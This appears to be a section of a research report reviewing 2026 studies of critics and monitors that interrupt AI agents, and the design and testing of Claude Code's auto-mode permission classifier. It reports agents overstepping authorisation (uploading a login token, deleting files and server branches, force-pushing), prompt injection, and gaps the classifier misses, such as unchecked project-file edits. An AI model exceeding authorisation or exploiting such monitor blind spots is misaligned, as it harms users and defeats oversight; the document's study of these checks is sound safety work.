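DS-MCM had the best score in every comparison. However, some of the differences are small, the first two benchmarks used samples of 100 questions, and the gain for Tongyi on GAIA wasn't statistically significant. The ordinary critic helped the two specialised agents little and lowered four of their eight scores, but it helped the general model much more. On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-30B gained 17 points with the ordinary critic and 24 with DS-MCM, so most of that improvement was possible without the new design.

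The ablations, also on BrowseComp-Plus, show that the records matter most. Without them, Tongyi's score fell from 62 to 53, only two points above its score with no monitor. Tongyi scored 57 without searching entropy, when the fast monitor ignored the documents and looked only at the agent's uncertainty. The other two agents showed the same order with smaller gaps. MiroThinker fell from 26 to 23 without the records and to 24 without searching entropy, and Qwen3-30B fell from 29 to 23 and 25, respectively.

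The gain from the records may come less from the experience they contain than from the model that wrote them. GPT-5.2 is stronger than any of the three agents, so its notes may have passed on some of its ability. A comparison with notes written by Qwen3-30B would have been useful. Still, the notes help with more than one type of question. Records from GAIA runs worked nearly as well on BrowseComp-Plus, with 60 for Tongyi and 25 for MiroThinker.

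### Does the advice catch errors?

DS-MCM adds text to the agent's context and removes nothing, so its gains must come from the advice. This doesn't prove that the advice corrects particular errors, since a general reminder to search more widely might also help. Sun and colleagues asked two people to judge suggestions from 100 randomly chosen steps where the slow monitor had intervened. Depending on the agent and benchmark, both people accepted 73% to 80% of them, compared with 59% to 69% for the ordinary critic. These rates roughly measure precision, but they don't show how many errors failed to trigger the monitor, which nobody counted.

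A second test used the Who&When benchmark from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), a set of failed multi-agent runs. Three experts had marked which agent caused each failure and at which step it made the decisive error, discussing doubtful cases until they agreed. GPT-5 found the exact step in 19.0% of the runs from a hand-designed system, and in 29.3% when it also had notes from other failures. On runs from automatically built systems, the notes raised its score from 14.3% to 50.8%. Because every run in the benchmark had failed, the test doesn't measure how often a critic would find fault with a successful run.

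DS-MCM slowed the two specialised agents by 3% to 7%, while the ordinary critic slowed them by 12% to 22%. On BrowseComp-Plus, for example, Tongyi's average time per question rose from 520 seconds to 541 with DS-MCM and 581 with the ordinary critic. Sun and colleagues report running time but not token use, and their figures exclude the work of producing and annotating the 500 earlier runs.

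## Critics that interrupt an agent mid-task, and when interrupting does harm

The ordinary critic in the deep-search tests sometimes made agents perform worse, and any critic that comments during a run can do the same. In one 2026 study, a small critic helped all six coding agents it advised. In another study from that year, a critic that predicted failure well cut one agent's success rate by more than 25 percentage points.

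### A small critic for a larger coding agent

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to advise larger coding agents. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the task, the trajectory so far and its own earlier comments. If the record is too long, the system drops the middle.

The critic then checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step, misunderstanding the problem, inventing tool results, or continuing after the work is done. For each error it finds, it writes one sentence of evidence and one on how to recover. It also rates the run as on track, in need of correction, or in need of critical intervention, and adds a sentence or two of general guidance. The agent sees all this before its next step and may ignore it. Once the agent has used 100 of its 150 steps, the critic is also instructed to recommend submitting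 any finished work before time runs out.

One task came from Django, a framework for building websites. The agent kept running a command that was supposed to insert a method into a file, and each run left duplicate copies. The trained critic pointed out the repetition, reported that the file was corrupted, and told the agent to edit it with a script instead. Ten steps later the agent submitted a correct patch.

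The small critics learned from a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6. With Opus as its critic, the coding agent Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, compared with 8.8% without a critic. But Opus raised the cost per issue more than fivefold, so Gandhi and colleagues trained the small models to reproduce its comments. They collected these comments by running two coding agents on 500 other issues and having Opus comment every five steps. They kept comments from failed runs too, because they thought a run's outcome depended more on the agent than on the critic.

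The small critics learned to name errors much as Opus did, but their advice was vague. Another model judged a sample of critiques and found 67% of Opus's guidance both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the student critic's. Another 53% of the student's guidance was broadly right but too vague to act on, and 18% was wrong. A second round of training addressed this. The 4-billion-parameter critic wrote ten critiques at each point, a judge picked the best and worst for correctness and clarity, and the training made the critic more likely to write the better one.

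### Why the critic may not write code

The critic's instructions forbid it from writing commands or code, proposing a technical solution, or saying where in the program to look. Gandhi and colleagues justify these limits by reasoning that the agent is the better programmer and tends to copy whatever it is given.

They checked for copying on 50 sample issues, with Opus as the critic commenting every five steps. When Opus was free to give details, it supplied more than 30% of the lines in the final patch on 23 issues. When it was banned from giving details, this happened on one. Allowing details also raised the share of issues solved from 26.8% to 40.6% for Qwen3-32B and from 38.2% to 48.0% for the larger Qwen3-Next, though in many of these cases the agent was just entering a solution that Opus had worked out.

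The agent can also copy the critic's mistakes. On an issue from Sphinx, a tool for producing documentation, Opus suggested either changing the existing code or adding a new class. The agent chose the new class and wrote 46 lines around it. The correct solution contains no such class, and the patch failed.

A small critic would presumably make more of these mistakes, which is the argument for the ban. The direct evidence is weak. With Qwen3-32B, critics trained on high-level comments scored 13.8%, compared with 12.6% for critics trained on detailed ones. With Qwen3-Next, the scores were 25.2% and 24.6%. These differences amount to six and three issues out of 500.

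The trained critic doesn't always obey the ban, either. On an issue from SymPy, a mathematics library, the agent was stuck because a missing component stopped the program from loading. The critic advised it to read the source code without running it, then named the file and line that contained the problem. The agent submitted a correct patch five steps later. The general advice may have been enough, but the line number may also have helped.

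### What the coding agents gained

The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues that each agent solved alone, with an untrained 4-billion-parameter critic, and with the best of the trained critics.

| Coding agent | Alone | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 |
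| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 29.4 |

Choosing the best critic for each agent after seeing the scores slightly inflates the last column, but all six gains are far too large to be due to chance.

Part of the improvement came from getting agents to finish. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a patch in 36.0% of its runs when it worked alone and in 83.4% with the trained critic. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-120B and o3-mini nearly always submitted a patch without the critic and still gained 14.4 and 10.4 points with it. The untrained critic got GPT-OSS-120B to submit every time but lowered its score. The advice also has to be good, and untrained critics gave poor advice. In a closer analysis, 330 of the 354 errors that the 8-billion-parameter critic flagged before training were failures to verify, and it usually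 advised the agent to run the test script.

The critic sometimes saved more money than it cost. Qwen3-Next needed fewer steps with the 8-billion-parameter critic, so the average cost per issue fell from $0.08 to $0.03, including the critic's own cost. The gains were smaller on 300 issues in nine programming languages that were absent from the critic's training, where both Qwen agents improved by two percentage points, or six issues each.

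Repeating advice doesn't always work. On another Django issue, the critic commented 13 times, often in nearly the same words, and the agent stopped acting on the comments.

Without a critic, each of the six agents failed at least 78% of the issues, so a critic could rescue many more runs than it could spoil.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tests a much simpler kind of critic, a model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads a run in progress and estimates the probability that the run will fail. If the estimate exceeds 60%, the system interrupts the agent. It either undoes the last action and lets the agent try again (rollback), or leaves the action in place and warns the agent that it may be about to fail, without saying what is wrong. The agent can take up to 15 actions, and the critic can interrupt up to three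 times.

On tasks it had not seen in training, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it rated a case from a failed run as riskier than a case from a successful run 94% of the time.

The team tried rollback and warnings, each with the critic's raw estimates and with estimates corrected for overconfidence. The table shows the percentage success rate for each agent alone and for the best and worst of these four set-ups. HotPotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several documents, and ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks.

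| Benchmark and agent | Alone | Best set-up | Worst set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
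| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

In the paper's summary, the effect on high-success tasks ranges from 0 to −26 points, which matches the results of the best set-ups on HotPotQA. MiniMax did worse on GAIA, where it lost 30 points even with its best set-up. GAIA had only 30 tasks here, so its smaller differences mean little. The only notable gain was Qwen's 2.8 points on ALFWorld, about six of 202 tasks.

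In one HotPotQA question, the task was to name the star of the sitcom *Roseanne* who appears in the film *Scream 2*. Qwen identified the answer, Laurie Metcalf, straight away, but the critic interrupted before it could give it. The agent then started a search, which the critic also interrupted, and it ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, MiniMax ended 3.3% of runs without an answer when it worked alone and 46.1% when it worked with the critic.

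Vasudev and colleagues traced the harm on HotPotQA to interruptions in the agent's first two steps, on questions it was about to answer correctly. They recommend not interrupting during those steps. The coding critic already follows this advice, since it never comments before the fifth step and is instructed to assume that the agent is on track unless there is clear evidence of trouble. But waiting isn't always better, since allowing only late interruptions on ALFWorld eliminated Qwen's gain.

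### Rescued runs and ruined runs

Vasudev and colleagues describe the net effect of a critic with a short formula:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Here p is the share of runs that would fail without the critic, r is the share of those failing runs that it rescues, and d is the share of good runs that it ruins. (Earlier in this report r stood for recall. Here it is the recovery rate.) The critic helps only if

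p > d / (r + d)

This is the same trade as in self-correction.

Recall and false alarms are hidden inside r and d. If the critic interrupts each run at most once, then

r = recall × c

d = false-positive rate × s

where c is the chance that an interruption rescues a failing run and s is the chance that it spoils a good one. Take some invented values: a recall of 80%, a false-positive rate of 20%, c = 0.2 and s = 0.3. Then r is 0.16 and d is 0.06. For an agent that fails 20% of its tasks, the change is

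0.2 × 0.16 − 0.8 × 0.06 = −0.016

or a loss of 1.6 points. For an agent that fails 80% of the time, the same critic adds 11.6 points. The break-even failure rate is about 27%. A critic that looks good on paper can therefore do harm simply because the agent is already good.

In one round of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen failed 42 without the critic. The critic rescued 7 of those but made Qwen fail 11 of the 58 it had otherwise answered correctly, so r was 17% and d was 19%. At these rates, the critic would help only if Qwen failed more than about 53% of the questions without it.

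Gandhi and colleagues report only net gains, but their confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of how many issues were gained and lost. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the agent with a critic solved an estimated 96 issues that the agent alone had failed, and failed about 16 that the agent alone had solved. That makes r about 24% and d about 15%, with a break-even point near 38%. For Qwen3-32B, the estimates are about 40 issues gained and 12 lost. Because Qwen3-32B alone had solved only 44, d was about 28%, and the break-even point is near 76%.

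Some of those losses would have occurred if the agent had run again without a critic. Even so, the critic that helped all six agents was apparently ruining a fair share of their good runs. It still produced a net gain because the agents had so few good runs to lose. We don't know whether it would help an agent that solves most issues alone, and I expect it wouldn't if that agent responded like Qwen3-32B.

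### How accurate was the accurate critic?

Vasudev and colleagues' figures support only part of their conclusion that the limiting factor is how agents respond to correction and that predicting failure better would help little.

In the same round of 100 questions, the critic interrupted 78 runs at least three times. Qwen would have failed only 42 of the questions on its own, so the critic must have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 runs that would have succeeded, or 62% of them. That is a very high false-positive rate for a critic with an AUROC of 0.98 on Qwen's runs. The two figures are compatible because AUROC measures only how well a critic ranks cases, regardless of where the threshold for interrupting is set. But changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. The team tried six values between 0.4 and 0.9, and Qwen did worse with the critic than without it at every one.

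The critic may also have been recognising hard tasks more than failing runs. Its 1,372 test examples came from 21 tasks. If an agent nearly always fails one task and nearly always solves another, a critic can score well by telling the tasks apart, which doesn't help it decide when a particular run has gone wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) argues for comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) adds that an alarm should count as useful only if the action it triggers fixes the failure.

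This critic did badly by that standard. Qwen solved 51% of the questions when the critic chose the moments to interrupt, and 49% when the system interrupted equally often at random.

Vasudev and colleagues also estimated the effect of a perfect predictor by counting interruptions only on runs that would otherwise have failed. On HotPotQA, this gave gains of 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. These gains are modest, as they note, but for MiniMax, perfect prediction would have turned a loss of about 25 points into a gain of 4. So better prediction matters a lot for avoiding harm, even if it can't make an uninformative warning very useful.

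The other big difference is that the coding critic tells the agent what it is doing wrong, while the critic Vasudev and colleagues tested gives an uninformative warning. They also tried replacing the warning with a short explanation written by the agent's own model. This helped Qwen a little, but not enough to beat having no critic, and it lowered MiniMax's score from 36.7% to 24.7%. This is a weak test of whether good advice helps, because the explanation came from the same model that made the mistake.

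### A trial on 50 tasks

Because r and d depend on the agent and the kind of task, Vasudev and colleagues suggest measuring them before using a critic. A developer runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic, counts the runs the critic rescued and the runs it ruined, and uses it only if the agent's failure rate is clearly above d / (r + d).

In a trial with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time. The critic rescued about 12% of the failing runs and ruined about 56% of the good ones. At those rates, interrupting helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time, so the test correctly predicted a gain. In the trial, rollback improved results by 4.7 points. On all 202 tasks, rollback improved them by 2.1 points and warnings by 2.8, both less than the 4 points that the experiment could reliably detect.

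The procedure is sensible and takes few resources, but 50 tasks is a small sample. When an agent solves only 11% of them, the estimate of how often the critic ruins a good run rests on about five successes. Repeating the trial helps, but it reuses the same few tasks. Vasudev and colleagues tested the procedure only on ALFWorld, and they warn that rates measured on one kind of task probably won't carry over to another.

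The paper's pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA are also hard to reconcile with its success rates. By those counts, the critic rescued 58 of GLM's failing runs and ruined 13 good ones, which would be a large net gain, yet GLM's score didn't rise in any set-up on either benchmark. The counts may measure something other than whole runs. The success rates are safer to rely on, and they are enough to show that the critic did harm.

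### Choosing when to interrupt

The Vasudev study interrupted agents whenever failure looked likely. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) asked a more useful question: at which step would an interruption improve the result? They took 1,864 recorded runs by two agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. At every step except the last, they inserted a message and let the agent finish the task again from there. They repeated this with four kinds of message, producing about 82,000 new endings.

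One kind of message came from a critic that checks the facts before it judges the agent's work. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone and web apps, this critic gets a copy of the apps in their current state, where it can look things up but is told to change nothing. For example, if the agent claims to have paid a bill, the critic can check whether the payment went through. If it judges the work correct, it stays silent. Otherwise, it sends a critique with a corrected next step. The other kinds of message were a reflection by the agent's own model, an action chosen by a stronger model, and advice based on a list of mistakes the agent had made on earlier tasks.

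Every kind of message, including those from a critic that checked the live apps, did harm when it arrived at a random step of a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Average losses reached 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen.

Knowing that a run would fail was little help in choosing the step at which to interrupt it. Li and colleagues computed 14 measures of the agent's uncertainty, and those that best identified failing runs were not the ones that best identified the steps where interrupting helped. Interrupting tended to help most in the middle of a run, while the first clear error usually came in the last third, so a critic that waits for an obvious mistake may be too late to do much about it.

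The paper's own system, VoS (Value of Steering), learns from the recorded endings how much a message at each step is likely to change the final score. It interrupts only if the expected gain exceeds a threshold, which is set so that VoS interrupts at most a chosen share of the successful training runs, between 5% and 30%. This caps the false-positive rate and so keeps d in the formula small.

The table shows each agent's score when it works alone and when VoS can interrupt it, at most once per task. WebShop is a simulated online shop.

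| Benchmark | Gemma alone | Gemma with VoS | Qwen alone | Qwen with VoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 69.0 | 73.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld | 74.5 | 82.6 | 52.5 | 71.1 |
| WebShop | 66.7 | 72.6 | 62.5 | 65.6 |

These agents were already succeeding more often than not, so interruption can help under the same conditions where Vasudev and colleagues found harm. But it has to be selective, since interrupting once in every AppWorld run lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points. Li and colleagues also tried the entropy trigger from DS-MCM, the deep-search monitor, with their own advice in place of its critic. On AppWorld, this combination raised Gemma's score to 71.2 and lowered Qwen's to 64.7.

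VoS got its best results with the advice based on earlier mistakes. During the run, Gemma gained 4.6 points on AppWorld with that advice but only 0.2 with the critic that checks the live apps. The critic did better when the system could wait until the run ended and then return to the best step, but its gain of 2.2 points was still half that of the other advice. It also used more tokens per call. This is disappointing because checking the live apps sounds obviously right, and the paper doesn't explain the result.

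Part of the benefit came from restarting the agent at the same step, because it may act differently the second time even without a message. After subtracting that effect, Li and colleagues still found VoS ahead of the earlier methods in 10 of 12 comparisons, but Qwen's gain on AppWorld during the run disappeared.

Setting up the method requires thousands of repeated runs for each agent and kind of task, and an environment that can be restored to any earlier state. A simulated shop can be restored this way, but a real one can't once the agent has emailed customers.

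### Trying again, or learning beforehand

A system can also let the agent finish an attempt and then decide whether to accept it. The critic in OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, scores the work and triggers a retry if the score is below a threshold. A retry can still replace a good result with a bad one, unless the system keeps both and picks the better one.

Vasudev and colleagues estimated that running each HotPotQA question twice and always keeping the better result would gain 6.7 to 11.0 points, more than ideal interruption would. Choosing the better result was much harder in practice. When the two attempts disagreed, their critic picked the right one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. These samples are tiny, but they give no reason to think that the same critic would be good at choosing between attempts.

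Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, use critiques to train the agent instead of interrupting it. The agent first attempts a set of training tasks. An expert model marks every action and, for each wrong one, writes an explanation and a corrected action. The agent then sees each mistake again with a note that the action was wrong, and learns to produce the explanation followed by the correction. During real tasks, no critic is present and the agent isn't asked to criticise itself.

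They tested four models on WebShop and on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. Training on the explanations as well as the corrected actions gave a higher success rate than training on the corrected actions alone in all eight cases, by 8.4 points on average. Much of that average gain comes from Nemotron 3 Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model, which went from 31.6% to 58.9% on WebShop. Without that case, the average gain is 5.6 points.

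Explanations alone worked better than corrections alone, by about 5 points on average, when the agent could see its mistake in both cases. This is surprising because the agents trained on explanations never practised the right action for the steps they had got wrong. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that learning to explain a mistake helps a model avoid it.

The expert could see the reference solution and the marking criteria, which a critic in a live run cannot. When the researchers took these away, the three smaller models they retested lost 7.5 points on average. With them, Gemma 4 31B improved from 53.1% to 61.0% on WebShop even when it acted as its own expert and learned from critiques of its own runs.

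## A gatekeeper that does not read reasoning: Claude Code's auto mode

An agent can ignore a critic's advice but not a refusal to run its command. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve or refuse before it ran a command or changed a file.

Users nearly always approve. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share of accepted requests at 93% and described the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the share was 97%. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them and only 3% of permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely. (They may also reject a plan because it is a poor plan, not a dangerous one.)

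Many users avoided the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. About half of command-line users had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything.

Auto mode gives the decision to a second model, the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode began as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. It mainly targets honest mistakes and *overeager actions*, which an agent takes to help the user but which exceed what the user authorised. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes one in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster and another in which an agent tried to alter a production database.

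Other companies' agents overreach too. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave four coding agents the same request to tidy up, and three destroyed a file named .env.old, the kind of file that often holds passwords. In paired scenarios, Claude Code never took an overeager action when the prompt included a declaration of consent, but took one in 17.1% of cases when the declaration was removed.

### One delete command, three tiers

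In a case adapted from Anthropic's log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in git, the system most programmers use to track versions of code. Some branches exist only on the user's machine, and others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

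In auto mode, this command goes through up to three tiers. The first allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, which excludes deleting branches. It also allows anything the user's own rules permit. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows every shell command, because otherwise the classifier would never check the commands that can do the most damage. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, stay in force.

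The second tier allows edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo later with git. The delete command doesn't qualify either, so it goes to the third tier, the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model outputs a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Most commands pass this stage and run immediately. A "yes" triggers the second stage, as should happen when an irreversible deletion follows a vague request. The same model then rereads the input, but with a final instruction to reason before deciding. Because the rest of the input is unchanged, the system can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

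The classifier compares the command with more than twenty block rules, then with a list of exceptions, and finally with what the user authorised. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. A request to clean up branches doesn't cover deleting a batch of them from the server, so the classifier should block the command.

The agent receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. It might delete only local branches, or show the user a list and ask. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

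In March, denials included the classifier's reason. They now usually include only the rule that the command broke, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*. This still gives the agent more information than the bare warnings that did harm in the tests by Vasudev and colleagues, because it concerns one particular command, but less than the small coding critic's comments, which included advice on how to recover.

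The user can lift many blocks by approving the action in a message. The message has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, which in this case would be the branches to delete. The approval covers only that action.

If the main agent delegates the deletion to a subagent, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message in the subagent's record, so the task looks fully authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instruction at the handover, when the user's own vague request is still available. It also reviews the subagent's actions at the end, in case a hostile web page has redirected the subagent, and adds a warning to the subagent's report if it finds a problem.

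### What the classifier doesn't read

In the design Anthropic described in March, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls. In the branch example, the classifier reads the request, the command that listed the branches and the command to delete them. It doesn't read the list that came back, and it wouldn't read a statement from the agent that all these branches were abandoned and safe to delete.

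Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action. Such a claim, like the leap-year agent's excuse, needn't be an attempt to deceive.

Tool results are a risk because a file or web page may contain instructions planted by an attacker, a technique known as *prompt injection*. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier hasn't read the file, so the planted text can't influence it directly. The classifier can still block the action, because the user never asked to send passwords anywhere. The agent does read the file, so a separate detector scans tool results first and adds a warning to suspicious ones.

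Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs on its collection of overeager actions. The classifier did worse when it read the agent's prose and tool results too. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. When it read only tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because it had no access to their requests.

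This supports the view that a checker can perform better when it sees less information. But Anthropic gives no error rates for the alternatives and doesn't separate the effect of adding the prose from that of adding the tool results, so the cause of the drop is as unclear as in the study of research decisions described earlier. Anthropic doesn't argue that reading the reasoning is useless. A checker that sees only actions can still catch an agent that conceals its intentions if those actions break a rule. But when the commands look harmless and only the reasoning reveals the problem, a monitor has to read the reasoning to notice it.

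Removing the tool results prevents the classifier from checking where the agent's information came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. In the branch example, it can't determine whether the branches are old. Anthropic accepts this limitation to make the classifier more resistant to prompt injection.

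Since March, Anthropic has restored some of the missing context, though the classifier still does not see the agent's account of it. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs git status and reports to the classifier whether there are uncommitted changes to lose. Before the agent pushes code or opens a pull request, the system checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. These additions fit the original argument because the program collects the facts, so the agent cannot present them in a way that favours its action. The classifier now also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent, but no longer reads simple lookups such as file searches.

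### Misses and false alarms

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of cases, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. (The default is now Sonnet 5.) The table shows the error rates after the first stage and after both stages.

| Test set | What counts as an error | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees' ordinary work | Blocking a harmless call | 8.5% | 0.4% |
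| 52 real overeager actions | Missing one | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out | Missing one | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release only actions that the first has flagged. It released about 95% of the false alarms, but also about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. Without the second stage, auto mode would have blocked roughly 850 of the 10,000 ordinary calls instead of 40, which few programmers would put up with.

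The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday risk and also the least certain. It corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, and Anthropic doesn't explain why.) The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, which may make the results look better than they would on new cases.

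In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server, although the user hadn't mentioned one. The request's wording is close to that of the branch request, which Anthropic says auto mode would block. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval for the new one.

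Anthropic tried to solve the problem by rewriting the prompt, but every change did more harm than good. More evidence about the agent might not help either, because the uncertainty is about what the user wanted, and the agent's reasoning contains only its guess about that.

### How many blocks are justified?

Anthropic doesn't say how common dangerous calls are, so the March figures don't determine precision. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. With a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the formula from the beginning of this report gives

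precision = (0.83 × 0.001) / (0.83 × 0.001 + 0.004 × 0.999) ≈ 0.17

so about 17% of blocks would be right. In 10,000 calls, the classifier would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones along with 40 harmless ones. If one call in 100 were dangerous, the precision would be about 68%, and if it were one in 10,000, about 2%. The first stage alone, at one in 1,000, would be right in only about 1% of its blocks.

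A precision of 17% is tolerable here because the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a wrong block, and the user may never notice. The same precision would be very poor for a reviewer whose comments people have to read. Still, if each harmless call has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, a long session with 200 such calls has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block.

Low precision also makes the usage figures harder to interpret. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. If dangerous calls are as rare as one in 1,000, most of those denials would be mistakes. Someone would have to examine the blocked commands to know how often the classifier is right.

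### Auto mode compared with people

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off permission checks, but arguably a step back for those who carefully review every command. To find out how people review commands in practice, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study.

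The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then had auto mode judge the same 1,053 commands.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
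|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode caught 937, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, which is direct evidence of fatigue. Auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session. Adding the tester's judgement to auto mode's would have stopped only six more commands.

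The gap is so large that I doubt any flaw in the study accounts for all of it, but the conditions favoured auto mode. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a programmer at work would. The dangerous command was also a substitute, so it presumably had little to do with what the tester had asked for. Auto mode is known to be weak at judging commands that look as though the user asked for them, and a random substitute rarely tests that. The study also doesn't compare how often people and auto mode block harmless commands.

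Anthropic's second comparison used real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

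These sessions are more realistic than the experiment, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode. People who chose auto mode may have worked on different tasks or with more care. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the share with serious harm will be lower there even if auto mode prevents no harm.

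Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples and retested it after Anthropic had strengthened it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and those it had held back.

Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests, as well as a prompt-injection test by Trajectory Labs that also covered Codex. The company benefits if users trust auto mode, since agents can then work longer without a person present.

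Based on these results, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions start in auto mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Unattended runs start in manual mode, which denies anything not approved in advance. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

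### Tests from outside Anthropic

Independent results are less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests where the user's aim was clear but the exact target, extent or risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

Part of the reason is that the second tier lets agents edit project files without the classifier checking the edits, and 93 of the 253 actions were edits of this kind. This gap mattered most for clean-up tasks, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the actions that went too far. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, agents got the same effect by editing files that record a system's state. Letting project edits through is reasonable if git can undo them, but much less safe if a project file controls something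 outside the project.

Even on the 160 actions it judged, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% because they tested a different workload. That is fair, since they wrote every request to be ambiguous. But real users make ambiguous requests too, and Anthropic's own analysis found the same difficulty in deciding what a user had agreed to. The test dates from April, before Anthropic added the information about git status and repositories.

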